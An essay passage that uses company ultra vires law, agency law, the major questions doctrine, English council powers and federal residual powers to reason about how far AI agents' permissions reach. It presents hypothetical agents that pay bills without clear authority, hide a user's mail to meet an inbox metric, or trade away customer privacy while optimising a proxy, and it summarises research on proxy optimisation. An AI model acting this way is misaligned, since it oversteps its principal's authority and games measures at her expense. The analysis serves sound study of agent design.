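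In 1880 the Lords did allow a company implied powers to do whatever was fairly incidental to its listed objects. But founders and lenders did not want to depend on what a judge would find incidental, so drafters wrote longer lists. By 1918, in *Cotman v Brougham*, the Lords had before them a rubber company whose objects filled about thirty sub-clauses, the last of which declared that each of the others should be read independently. The company had underwritten shares in an oil business, and the Lords held that it had the power to do so. Lord Wrenbury complained that drafters used the memorandum "to bury beneath a mass of words the real object or objects" of the company.

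In 1966 the Court of Appeal went further in *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties*. It upheld a clause that let a housebuilder carry on any other business its directors thought they could usefully combine with its own, so the directors' opinion was enough to add a business to the list.

Parliament eventually reversed the default. Under section 31 of the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them. Even if they do, section 39 prevents anyone from arguing that the restriction left the company without the capacity to act, so an outsider in Riche's position would no longer lose his contract on that ground. Directors who ignore the restriction breach their duty to the company under section 171.

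The lists grew partly because the founders who wrote them were limiting their own companies, so they had good reason to make the lists broad. A principal who writes a mandate for someone else has more reason to be careful. But if a developer drafts an AI agent's permissions and the user only accepts them, the developer has much the same incentive as the founders, because each missing permission makes the product less useful.

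### What an agent may reasonably infer

Under American agency law, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to do so. The belief must rest on what the principal has said or done towards the agent. Section 2.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, sets out this test.

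Section 2.02 adds to the granted powers any acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. If not, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty.

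Opening the plumber's attachment easily passes this test, but on the facts so far, paying him does not. The agent can sort the inbox without paying the bill and label it with the due date. The woman saved her card for her own purchases, so finding it in the browser is weak evidence that she wants the agent to use it. The official commentary also warns agents against inferring authority for acts whose legal consequences are significant and separate from those of the act requested, and settling a debt is separate from sorting messages.

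The answer could change if the agent had paid the plumber's last three bills and she had thanked it each time. It could then reasonably believe that she wanted the fourth paid, unless it had since read a message in which she called that bill a mistake.

The American Law Institute did not write these sections for software. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, because incentives and penalties do not work on a program as they do on a person. They use the law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and rely on engineering to achieve this. The test of implied authority can be used this way, because engineers can ask what a reasonable person would infer, without deciding whether a program has beliefs.

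In a hypothetical from Desai and Riedl, a user tells an agent to "plan and book" a two-week trip to Bora Bora. The user has expressly authorised the booking, and paying for it is plainly incidental to that. But the instruction gives no price, so the agent still has to infer how much the user is willing to spend.

### Clear words for large powers

American judges also stop implied powers from growing by requiring clearer wording for more important powers, a rule they call the major questions doctrine. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the federal environmental agency's power to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency had used this power to set limits that the industry could meet only by moving generation from coal to cleaner sources. Six justices held that a change on that scale needed clear authorisation from Congress, which the phrase did not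 provide.

A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules on student loans did not let the government cancel $430 billion of debt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained the doctrine with the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. The instruction literally covers the trip, but Barrett thought a reasonable person would take it to mean something like ice cream or a film. Context could change that reading, for example if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter or the babysitter were the children's grandmother.

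Justice Elena Kagan dissented in both cases. She argued that members of Congress often write broadly on purpose, because they know they lack expertise and cannot foresee how circumstances will change. In her view, judges who insist on specific words take away a power Congress meant to give. Kagan would read each grant in context, with some common sense about how Congress usually delegates, and without favouring either side.

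The dispute returned in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after he declares an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country, with rates reaching 145% on most Chinese goods. The Court held by six votes to three that the law does not authorise any tariffs.

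Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts, joined by Barrett and Justice Neil Gorsuch, noted that no president had used the law for tariffs in its half-century. When Congress delegated tariff powers in other laws, it used words such as "duty" and set caps, time limits or procedures. Kagan, writing for the other three, reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The law combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, making 99 possible powers, and she found that none of the 98 besides the disputed one raises revenue. The dissenters accepted the doctrine but thought the law was clear enough to satisfy it, and would in any case have made an exception for foreign affairs.

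Kagan reached this result without the doctrine, so the result is poor evidence that courts need it. The doctrine's supporters also disagree about what it is. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counted four opinions in the case that embrace it, each in a different way.

The disagreement between Gorsuch and Barrett matters most for agents. Barrett regards the demand for clarity as part of finding a text's most natural meaning. Gorsuch replied that rollercoasters are fun, so the meaning of "fun" cannot explain what the babysitter did wrong. He argued that people object to the trip because she is acting for someone else, and they expect an agent to have clear permission for anything extraordinary. The same trip might have been fine if one parent had left the children with the other.

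Gorsuch found the same expectation in old private law. In 1786 an English court held that the Company of Cutlers could not seize a member's badly made forks. Parliament had given it broad power to regulate its members, but no express power to confiscate their goods. In 1827 another court held that a power of attorney to act "generally" for a man did not let his agent accept debts in his name. Under an 1841 decision, a mine manager could not borrow on the owner's credit even in a sudden emergency, though a separate doctrine of necessity gives agents some emergency powers. Barrett thought such cases reveal a convention that helps readers find the natural meaning of a grant, but she did not think they entitled judges to reject that meaning in favour of a narrower one.

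### Small steps implied, large steps express

The doctrine suggests that an AI agent may infer permission for small steps but should wait for explicit permission before taking large ones. What the agent may do then depends largely on how it measures the size of a step.

A granted power does not necessarily include every less damaging act. In the tariff case, the government argued that a president who may ban imports altogether must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The Supreme Court answered that tariffs differ from the listed powers in kind, not degree, because they raise revenue. Likewise, permission to delete any message does not let the woman's agent forward one to her accountant. Forwarding seems milder because it destroys nothing, but it discloses her private correspondence. The cutler's forks were probably not worth much, but the company still lost because taking a man's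 property is a different kind of act from regulating his work.

Small steps can also add up. Archiving one newsletter is trivial, but archiving 40,000 messages overnight could hide something the user needs. In *Wickard*, this reasoning enlarged the power of Congress, but here it is a reason to read an agent's authority more narrowly. Some coding agents already work under a rule of this type, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise them to delete a project's branches (parallel lines of code) in bulk.

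The threshold for permitting an action is a better measure than size because it depends on both what the principal stands to lose and what she stands to gain. If the gain is *V* and the loss is *L*, the agent must be at least *L*/(*V* + *L*) confident that she would approve. Suppose paying the plumber on time saves a £20 late fee, while paying a bill she disputes costs her the full £180. The agent then needs to be 90% confident. For the old data disk, it needs to be 99% confident.

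Judges have described a sliding scale like this before. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), which Gorsuch cites, Lord Camden said that the law behind an official act should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". The arithmetic also supports Gorsuch's version of the rule over Barrett's, at least for agents. If an agent thinks it 70% likely that the woman wants the bill paid, payment is the most natural reading of her wishes, but the agent should still ask before paying.

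Gorsuch's justification is partly constitutional and applies less well to AI agents. If a court wrongly reads a power into a statute, Congress may never get it back, because the president can veto the repeal. A private principal can withdraw an agent's authority whenever she likes, so a mistaken inference is less serious for her. This holds only if she notices the mistake and can undo what the agent has done, since revoking its access will not restore a deleted disk.

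Kagan's objection applies well to AI agents. A man going into hospital might tell his agent to "deal with everything until I'm out". If the agent refuses to pay his rent because he never mentioned rent, it defeats the purpose of a grant he deliberately made broad. His broad wording raises the chance that he would approve, and the risk of eviction raises the value of acting. The sliding scale takes account of both, while a rule that always required express words would ignore them and wrongly deny the agent the power to pay.

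A flat rule that agents must refuse every large step their mandates do not name would also change how people draft mandates. After *Ashbury*, courts read companies' objects clauses strictly, so lawyers wrote very long ones. Developers would likewise list every large step on a permission screen that few users would read. A user who clicked "allow" beside "make payments" would then have given express authority to pay a disputed bill without having thought about one.

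The agent also has to judge for itself whether a step is major. Judges decided whether the tariffs were a major question about a year after the president began to impose them. The woman's agent has to decide by Friday, with no court to consult, and it may class the payment as minor if its training inclines it to finish tasks. A developer can remove some of that discretion by listing kinds of action that always need explicit permission, such as spending money, deleting data or making promises to outsiders, so that the agent has to use its own judgement only for kinds not on the list.

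## Where a list of prohibitions leaves gaps

If the woman ends her note with "and whatever else seems useful", her agent may do anything except delete messages or write to her employer. Suppose she also judges it by how few messages are left in her inbox each evening. The agent could archive everything unread, or create a filter that sends new mail straight to a folder she never opens. She banned deletion because she wanted to be able to find her messages, but either act could make her lose them without breaking a rule.

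General power with listed limits tends to fail when the agent takes the easiest route to its goal that the limits don't block. That route often sacrifices something the principal valued but forgot to protect.

### The attributes nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved how bad the result can be when the gap is in an agent's objective. In its model, the principal values *L* attributes of the world, but the objective she gives the agent covers only *J* of them. Resources are limited, so once the agent has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

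Suppose a company's AI agent divides a weekly customer-support budget of £2,400 between fast replies, accurate answers and the privacy of customers' data. The company scores all three and cares about the sum. A score of 0 on any of them costs £100, each extra point doubles the cost, and scores can be negative. Because privacy is hard to measure, the company tells the agent to maximise speed plus accuracy.

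| | Speed | Accuracy | Privacy | Agent's objective | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| £800 on each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| £100 on privacy | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| £3 on privacy | 3.6 | 3.6 | −5 | 7.2 | 2.2 |

The company gains at first because it was spending too much on privacy. After the even split, the agent's objective keeps rising while the company's total falls. The last cut takes five points off privacy and saves only £97, which adds about 0.1 to speed and accuracy combined.

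Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent settles at an optimum, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lower bound. If privacy were above that bound, the agent could cut it slightly, spend the money saved on speed and score better, so it would not yet be at an optimum.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility the principal names, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If this holds and an attribute missing from her objective can fall low enough, fully optimising that objective pushes her utility below the level she named, no matter which attributes the objective covers. The support budget meets this condition because speed and accuracy can never add up to more than about 7.2, so they cannot make up for an unlimited fall in privacy.

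In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the theorem depends on how low a score can actually fall. If the privacy score could not fall below 2, the agent would raise the company total from 8 to 8.6. The condition also excludes every principal who has a worst possible outcome, although an agent can plainly harm such a principal too.

Neth proposes a different condition. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today, then full optimisation leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. The company meets this condition if privacy can fall to 0, since its total would then be at most 7.0. Neither version of the result shows how soon the harm will arrive.

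### From objectives to prohibitions

In this model, a prohibition can act as a lower bound. If the company adds "never let privacy fall below 2", the agent will cut privacy to exactly 2. People often set limits at the worst level they could tolerate, and an agent that optimises hard makes that level the normal one. A limit of 3 would have given the company its best total, but the company would have needed to know the right level already to choose it. A limit on privacy also doesn't protect a fourth attribute, such as staff morale, that nobody mentioned.

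The analogy depends on the agent continuing to optimize. An inbox agent that stops once it has labelled the messages gains nothing from the gap in its rules. The omitted attribute must also take up resources the agent could use elsewhere, and many unlisted attributes, such as the colour of a label, don't.

A list of permissions offers limited protection against this failure. The support agent could do all the damage in the table even if it were authorized only to move money between three budget lines. The theorem is an argument against default-permit mainly because broader powers give the agent more ways to trade away what the principal forgot to mention.

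*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a complete list of values may not be enough. It studies agents that care about every attribute the principal values but trade them off differently. Some such agent would choose the state the principal likes least among all those in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. If the support agent gave privacy a twelfth of the weight of speed, it would spend £96 on privacy, and the company's total would again be about 7.0.

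The paper also describes a railway junction with two switches, which allow four settings. The agent agrees with its operators about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. An agent that searches for the highest score will choose the crash. Similarly, a list of prohibitions with one gap may be little safer than a list with ten if the agent searches thoroughly. But the theorems prove only that such an agent could pass a test of how closely its values match the principal's, not how likely training is to produce one.

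In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that earns even a slight reward for reaching a useful halfway point stays there instead of going on to the goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps without intending to deceive anyone. It recommends judging a model on measures of the goal that developers kept out of its training. A developer could test prohibitions similarly, by giving an agent half the list and checking how often it breaks the other half.

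Another response is to make the agent search less hard for the best action. Cross's team suggests "quantilizers", which pick from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting an agent's optimising power.

### How English councils got a general power

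English councils have worked under both defaults. They began under default-deny, the rule under which Somerset's council lost the stag-hunting case. Section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972 also let them do anything incidental to their functions, but judges read it narrowly. In one case, they held that a council could not charge developers for advice before a planning application, because charging was only "incidental to the incidental".

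In 2000 Parliament let councils do anything to promote the economic, social or environmental well-being of their areas. *The General Power of Competence*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Sandford, 2021), reports that an official evaluation eight years later found councils seldom used this power and tended to rely on more specific ones. Whether they used it depended largely on their lawyers' advice.

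Ten London boroughs set up a company to insure one another. The UK Supreme Court's *Brent London Borough Council and others v Risk Management Partners Limited* (2011) records that Brent expected to save at least 15% on its premiums. Brent's officers had advised that it had the power to join. It put in £160,500 of capital, guaranteed up to £609,500 and paid £520,328 in premiums.

Risk Management Partners, a commercial insurer that had bid for Brent's business, challenged the scheme. In April 2008 the High Court ruled that Brent had no power to take part, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2009. The Law Gazette reported that section 111 did not authorise taking part, although taking out insurance is clearly incidental to a council's work. Patten (2008) explained in *Unlawful conduct* that a council also could not join such a mutual to save money on its insurance. According to Public Finance's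 *Keep it simple*, the ruling affected every other council in the scheme because they had all relied on the well-being power.

Mutual insurance was not new to councils. An insurer they had helped to found in 1903 provided most of their insurance until it stopped trading in 1992. Parliament passed a specific power for such schemes in November 2009, but it was still not in force in February 2011, nearly three years after the first ruling. By then the boroughs' company was in provisional liquidation, and six other damages claims against its members were pending in the High Court. Under default-deny, a false denial can last until the list is amended.

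The case also showed that a broad grant of power differs from a default-permit rule, because the boroughs still had to prove that their scheme came within "well-being", and they failed. *Localism Bill* (2011), the Department for Communities and Local Government's assessment of the next reform, cited both how little the power had been used and the doubt the judgment had created about it.

Section 1 of the Localism Act 2011 gave councils the power "to do anything that individuals generally may do". According to the explanatory notes, this includes things no public body has done before. A council may not use the power to do what other legislation forbids, to raise taxes or to change its own system of government. It may trade for a commercial purpose only through a company, and may not trade in services it already has a duty to provide.

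### What councils did with it

The Local Government Association, which represents councils, had asked for the change. It welcomed a power to deal with local issues "without having to seek new legislation first", as Local Government Lawyer reported in *General power of competence at heart of "ground breaking" Localism Bill*. Councils no longer had to identify a benefit to their area, as the well-being power had required. Some set up trading companies.

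The general power has also helped people whom the listed powers did not cover. The London borough of Camden refused support to a foreign national because the Care Act 2014 gave it no power to help. In 2016 the High Court agreed that the Act gave Camden no such power, but ruled that the refusal breached the claimant's human rights and that Camden had acted unlawfully by not using its general power. Under the old default, Camden might have had no lawful way to help.

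Councils found gaps as well. Ministers believed that some were using the general power to build social or affordable homes and recording them outside the account that policy required. Ministers threatened to use a specific power from 1989 to order the homes back into that account. Small firms that sold memorials complained about competition from councils. In 2018 opponents of a development partnership in Haringey argued that its main purpose was commercial, so the council should have used a company. The limit on "commercial purpose" left the court to decide how much commerce counts, and the opponents lost because it found the commercial elements peripheral.

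The new default also didn't end arguments about whether councils had the power to do particular things. On 10 February 2012 the High Court ruled that Bideford Town Council had no power to include prayers in its formal meetings. The government brought section 1 into force eight days later, well ahead of schedule, but some lawyers doubted that it covered prayers. Parliament settled the matter with a specific Act in 2015.

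Some councils have since lost large sums on commercial ventures. Woking, in Surrey, announced in 2023 that it faced a deficit of about £1.2 billion after borrowing heavily to lend to its own companies for property development. Thurrock, in Essex, had similar trouble after borrowing to invest in solar farms. The general power may have made it easier to set up companies, but councils borrow and invest under powers listed in a 2003 statute, so requiring a listed power for every act would not have prevented the borrowing. Sandford does not attribute any losses to the general power, and notes that a 2003 Act already let councils trade in some services.

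### Standards behind the rules

A principal can add a broad standard to her specific rules to cover gaps that nobody has found yet. English councils were already subject to such a standard. The barrister Tim Kerr, whom Sandford quotes, expected courts to keep requiring councils to act rationally, follow fair procedures and ignore irrelevant considerations, even when using the general power.

Tax law relies on the same method because taxpayers have good reason to look for gaps. In 2013 the UK adopted a general anti-abuse rule, a narrow form of what other countries call a general anti-avoidance rule. It lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an "abusive" scheme that complies with every specific rule. A scheme is abusive only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the relevant tax provisions. The authority must prove this, and must first refer the scheme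 to an independent panel. The panel's first opinion, in 2017, was about a scheme that rewarded employees with gold.

The drawback is uncertainty, since a taxpayer can follow every specific rule and still lose. The British test restores some certainty by prohibiting only schemes that no one could reasonably defend, so it allows some aggressive ones. A similar standard would stop the woman's agent from hiding her mail, which no reasonable principal would accept, but it would not settle whether the agent should pay the plumber, because reasonable people could disagree about that.

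### Loyalty

A duty of loyalty restricts the agent's purposes and conflicts of interest, so it can cover acts the principal never imagined. In *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942), a cinema company wanted to lease two more cinemas through a subsidiary but could not afford all the subsidiary's shares. Its directors bought some themselves and later sold them at a profit. The House of Lords made them hand the profit to the company, although they had acted honestly.

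A strict ban on unauthorised profits is fairly easy to apply, but it may deter deals that would benefit both sides. The wider duty to act in the principal's interests covers more but is harder to apply, because people disagree about what those interests are. Loyalty keeps an agent from trying to exploit a gap, but the agent may still not know what the principal values, and the gap exists because she didn't write that down. The woman's agent could hide her mail in good faith, believing that she wants an empty inbox above all.

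### Limits on effects

A rule such as "leave every message where I can find it" restricts the effect of the agent's actions, so it covers deletion, hidden folders and tricks nobody has invented yet. But it is harder to apply than a ban on deletion, because the agent has to predict where the user would look and which messages they could find.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a strict version works in their model. If the agent leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, and its objective values the others as the principal does, any gain in the objective is an equal gain for her. But this restriction can also prevent improvements. In the support example, keeping privacy at 4 would cost £1,600 a week. The agent cannot improve on the even split of the other £800, so the company would stay at 8 when it could have reached 9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to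 make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

They also consider a principal who can change the objective at regular intervals. If the agent may destroy resources, the only way she can guarantee that she won't end up worse off is to switch it off immediately. If it cuts omitted attributes only to free resources for the ones it is maximising, she can do better by telling it to maximise the attributes where a small increase in resources helps her most. At the start of the example, an extra pound does four times as much good on speed or accuracy as on privacy, so the company's original objective was right until spending reached the even split, when the company needed to stop or redirect the agent. Improvement is guaranteed only for small changes, so the agent must not move faster than the principal can review its work.

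The two remedies together lead to the best possible outcome. At each review, the principal names only the attributes where extra spending helps most and least, and the agent holds the rest constant. Neth replies that to do this, the principal would have to measure every attribute and know what it is worth to her, but that she gave the agent an incomplete objective because she couldn't do that.

Neth's own, more modest suggestion is that the principal should stop the agent when things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better objective. The principal would only have to notice the direction of change, but even that may take too long. The company would see faster replies within days, but it might not discover a leak of customer data for a year.

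## Radio in three federations and the change of default in Wales

English councils exchanged listed powers for a general one in 2012, but they did most of their work under other statutes both before and after, so their record can't isolate the effect of the default. Two other cases come closer to doing so. In the early 1930s, courts in Canada, Australia and the United States dealt with the regulation of radio, which none of the three constitutions mentioned. In 2018, Wales changed from one default to the other while keeping the same legislature and courts.

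The central government gained control of radio in all three countries, even though the national Parliament holds the residual power only in Canada and the states hold it in the other two. The default therefore does not always decide who governs a new invention.

### Canada: two routes to the same answer

Section 92 of Canada's 1867 constitution gives the provinces "property and civil rights" and local works, but leaves to Parliament the telegraphs, railways, canals and other undertakings that connect one province with another. Parliament also has a general power over whatever the provincial list leaves out. When the federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada in 1931 whether Parliament could regulate radio, the judges could therefore say yes either because radio was on the federal list or because it was not on the provincial one.

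The judges held by three votes to two that Parliament could regulate radio. Justice Newcombe, whose opinion Bird reprints in *Documents of Canadian Broadcasting* (1988), thought radio undoubtedly concerned the peace, order and good government of Canada, and he was not satisfied that it belonged to any class of subjects reserved to the provinces. On that reasoning, Parliament has power over a subject whenever the provinces fail to show that it is theirs. The legal scholar Rémillard records that the majority also relied on listed federal powers over the post, defence, navigation and lighthouses, and on the clause about undertakings that connect one province with another.

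Justice Rinfret dissented because he thought the provincial list already covered radio. A transmitter is property in a province, and the person who operates it exercises a civil right there. The signal crosses the border, but so does the music of a brass band playing near the border, and that doesn't put the band under federal control. He argued that the telegraph clause was about physical things under one operator's control, whereas a broadcaster doesn't know who owns the receivers.

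Rinfret also refused to let Parliament use the residual clause, outside a national emergency, to take over a provincial subject merely because central control would work better. The provinces could agree on how to divide the frequencies. Much of the interference came from stations in the United States, which no Canadian legislature could silence.

The case went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, which ruled for Parliament in 1932. Viscount Dunedin reasoned first that Canada had joined an international radio convention, and that neither list included laws to carry out such an agreement, so those laws came under Parliament's general power. His second ground was that broadcasting fell within the word "telegraphs" and the phrase about connecting undertakings. He cited the Oxford dictionary, which gave the original meaning of "telegraph"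 as an apparatus for transmitting messages to a distance, and he described an undertaking as an arrangement that uses physical things but is not itself a physical thing.

The second ground would have been enough on its own, so the case doesn't show that Parliament needed the residual power to govern radio. The first ground also proved weaker than it looked. In 1937 the Privy Council held that Parliament could not regulate wages and working hours across Canada just because the country had ratified conventions on them, since those subjects belonged to the provinces.

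Federal control of radio later extended to cable television, although cable systems run along local wires. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned in the 1970s that cable companies depend on broadcasting stations and are "merely a link in a chain" that ends at the viewer's set. Three dissenting judges accepted that radio was federal but doubted that every system that picks up a radio signal must be federal too.

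### Australia: "other like services"

On 26 September 1934, officials visited Dulcie Williams in Surry Hills, Sydney, and found a radio playing a broadcast. She had no listener's licence, and a magistrate fined her £1 with eight shillings in costs. She appealed, arguing that the federal Parliament had no power over broadcasting. Unlicensed listeners had made this argument for years. In 1929, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number. 1453*, a Melbourne magistrate had fined one of them £2 pending a High Court decision on the question.

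Australia's federal list includes "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". Rich and Evatt, two of the judges who heard Williams's appeal, traced the last three words to American experience. The US Constitution mentions only "post offices and post roads", so when the electric telegraph arrived, some objected that Congress had no power over it. The objection failed, but it led Australia's drafters to write a clause that could cover inventions they hadn't thought of.

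The High Court of Australia, in *The King against Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935), upheld the fine by five votes to one, but the five disagreed on what makes one service "like" another. Chief Justice Latham reasoned that post, telegraph and telephone share the function of communication, as do broadcasting and any future form of communication. Justice Starke compared the means of transmission and saw little difference between electrical signals that travel through a wire and signals that travel without one. Latham had rejected that test, arguing that a power over the post is not a power over horses, even though the post office uses them. Justices Rich and Evatt thought broadcasting was a telephonic service in its own right, and Justice McTiernan followed the Privy Council's Canadian decision.

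Justice Dixon, who dissented, also looked at function but described it more narrowly. The listed services let one person send a message to another, while a radio listener cannot start or answer one. He agreed that the clause covered undiscovered means of communication between individuals, but thought broadcasting was closer to a public performance with a very large audience.

The phrase "other like services" is a residual clause for one field in a constitution that otherwise leaves the residue to the states. People often end an agent's list of tasks with a similar phrase, which raises the same question that divided the judges. Suppose a user lets her agent "archive, label and do similar things with my messages". Forwarding a message to her accountant is similar by Starke's test, because it takes a click in the same program, but not by a test of function, because archiving and labelling keep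 her messages private. Function is the safer test for an agent, although Latham and Dixon both used it and disagreed.

### The United States: a power the Supreme Court took for granted

American judges dealt with radio under Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. In *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Bros.* (1933), a station in Gary, Indiana, wanted a frequency that two Chicago stations shared. The commission gave it to the Gary station, partly because Illinois had more than its share of broadcasting capacity and Indiana had less. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision.

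The Court said little about whether Congress could regulate radio. It wrote that "no question is presented" on that point and that "no state lines divide the radio waves". The Chicago stations had challenged the commission's decision, not Congress's authority, so the Court assumed the federal power without deciding whether it existed.

Other broadcasters had contested it. In *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co* (1929), a company that wanted to broadcast after the commission had refused it a licence argued that the Radio Act of 1927 was invalid. It lost in the District Court for Northern Illinois. By the end of the 1930s, the remaining doubt concerned stations whose signals stayed within one state. Socolow's *The Law of Radio Broadcasting* (1939) dealt separately with local stations that interfere with interstate ones.

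### Who wins when the judge is unsure

The default did change which level of government had to show that radio was on its list. In Canada, on Newcombe's approach, it was the provinces, and in Australia it was the federal government. An undecided judge would therefore have found for Parliament in Canada and for Dulcie Williams in Australia.

Rinfret and Dixon both dissented in favour of local control, but only Dixon relied on the default rule. Rinfret would have given radio to the provinces because he found it on the provincial list, even though Parliament held the unlisted powers. Dixon found radio on no list, so he would have left it to the states, which held the unlisted powers.

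The three wins for central government are weaker evidence than they seem, because judges in all three countries had the same practical reason to read their constitutions as favouring a single regulator: radio signals cross borders and interfere with one another. Dixon remarked that the Australian states seemed content to let the federal government have the power. An invention that fits the lists of powers less easily would be a fairer test.

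Australia's constitution lists the federal Parliament's powers, and aviation is not on the list. In 1936 the High Court held that Parliament could regulate interstate and overseas flights and carry out the international convention on air navigation, but had no general power over flying within a state. The list contains no broader phrase, such as "railways, shipping and other like transport", that might have covered it. A 1937 referendum proposed adding aviation to the list. Most voters supported the proposal, but it failed because it did not carry a majority of the states.

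Canada reached the opposite result in 1952, when its Supreme Court struck down a Manitoba municipality's by-law against building an aerodrome on certain land. The Court held that aviation belonged exclusively to Parliament. A list of powers written in 1867 could not have mentioned aviation, and it contained no word that could be read to cover it, as "telegraphs" had been read to cover radio. Chief Justice Rinfret, who had dissented in the radio case, presided.

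The two countries diverged on aircraft, as their defaults would lead us to expect. The difference was smaller in practice than in law, because the Australian states soon passed legislation adopting the federal flying rules. But the states did so by choice and could have reversed that decision.

### Canada narrows its residual power

Canadian judges have never applied Parliament's general power as broadly as its wording allows. By the time of the radio case, the Privy Council had largely confined it to emergencies, as Rinfret's dissent reflects. The judges worried that if an effect on the rest of the country were enough to bring a subject under the general power, little would remain of the provincial list. American justices later had much the same worry in a case about guns near schools.

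In 1946, in a case about alcohol, the Privy Council widened Parliament's general power again. It held that Parliament could act without an emergency if the real subject of a law went beyond local or provincial interests and concerned the country as a whole. Lawyers call this the "national concern" branch, and the courts have been trying to limit it since.

The most recent major test was about climate change. In 2018 Parliament passed the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act, which applies a federal charge on emissions in any province whose own pricing is not strict enough. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged the law, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled it constitutional by six votes to three (*Case in Brief*, 2021).

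Chief Justice Richard Wagner's majority opinion asks three things of a law that relies on national concern:

- The matter must be important enough to the country as a whole to justify considering the doctrine.
- It must be a single, distinct and indivisible matter. It must differ in kind from what the provinces regulate, and the provinces must be unable to deal with it themselves.
- Its effect on provincial powers must be acceptable, given how the constitution divides authority.

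The second step is the hardest. Provinces count as unable to deal with a matter only if they could not constitutionally achieve the result alone or together, if one province's refusal to take part would jeopardise the scheme in the others, and if that refusal would cause grave harm outside its borders. Wagner held that carbon pricing met these conditions. A province that refuses to price emissions can undo reductions made by others, and no province can make another take part.

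The Court's description of the law mattered. If the Court had defined the subject as "greenhouse gas emissions", federal authority could have reached into farming, heating, transport and most of industry, and the law might well have failed the third step. Wagner called the matter "minimum national standards of GHG price stringency to reduce GHG emissions", which leaves the provinces free to price emissions as they like above the minimum. Bankes, Leach and Olszynski (2021) pay particular attention to the breadth of the matter and the test of provincial inability in their commentary on the case.

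The three dissenters gave different reasons. Bankes and colleagues report that Justice Suzanne Côté accepted the majority's version of the test. She also accepted its description of the Act's subject, but objected that the Act let the federal cabinet decide so much that the supposed national standards were whatever ministers chose. Justice Russell Brown thought that the Act regulated property, trade and industry within the provinces, which the provincial list already covers. The federal charge applied only where a province had not priced emissions sufficiently, which he took as proof that the provinces had the power to price them. He argued that calling the standards "minimum" and "national" could not turn a provincial subject into a federal one. Justice Malcolm Rowe agreed with Brown and treated the residual power as a last resort, available only when a matter cannot fit under any listed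 power, federal or provincial.

The law firm Torys, in *Supreme Court upholds Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), reads the decision as expanding Parliament's power to matters previously classed as provincial. It adds that both levels of government may regulate such a matter from different angles, with the federal law prevailing in a conflict. Both points are right, but the test still leaves Parliament with much less power than the clause seems to give it. The majority put the burden on the federal government to produce evidence at each stage. On questions of national concern, this reverses Newcombe's approach in 1931, when he asked whether the provinces could prove that radio was theirs.

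If the holder of a residual power must justify each use of it, the power is no longer quite a default. An AI agent's general power to do "whatever else seems useful" could shrink in the same way, since a reviewer might accept its use only where the agent can show why it should act instead of the principal. The agent would then have to show more than that paying the plumber's invoice is useful. If the woman can pay it herself tonight, the agent should leave it to her, but if she can't be reached until after the deadline, the agent has a better case for paying it.

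### Wales under a list of subjects

The United Kingdom is not a federation, because its Parliament can still legislate for Scotland and Wales on any subject. But Parliament created legislatures in both and gave them opposite defaults.

Under the Scotland Act 1998, the Scottish Parliament may legislate on anything except a list of reserved matters, such as defence, foreign affairs and the currency. A 1978 Act, which never took effect, would have listed the devolved powers instead. In 1997 the government rejected that approach because the list would have needed frequent updating and might have led to regular disputes over what it covered.

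After a referendum in 2011, the Welsh Assembly could pass Acts under the Government of Wales Act 2006 on a list of subjects grouped under twenty headings, including agriculture, education, health and the Welsh language. This is called the "conferred powers" model, while Scotland's is called the "reserved powers" model. A provision was valid if it related to a listed subject and did not fall within a stated exception. Judges had to decide what a provision related to from its purpose, taking its effect into account.

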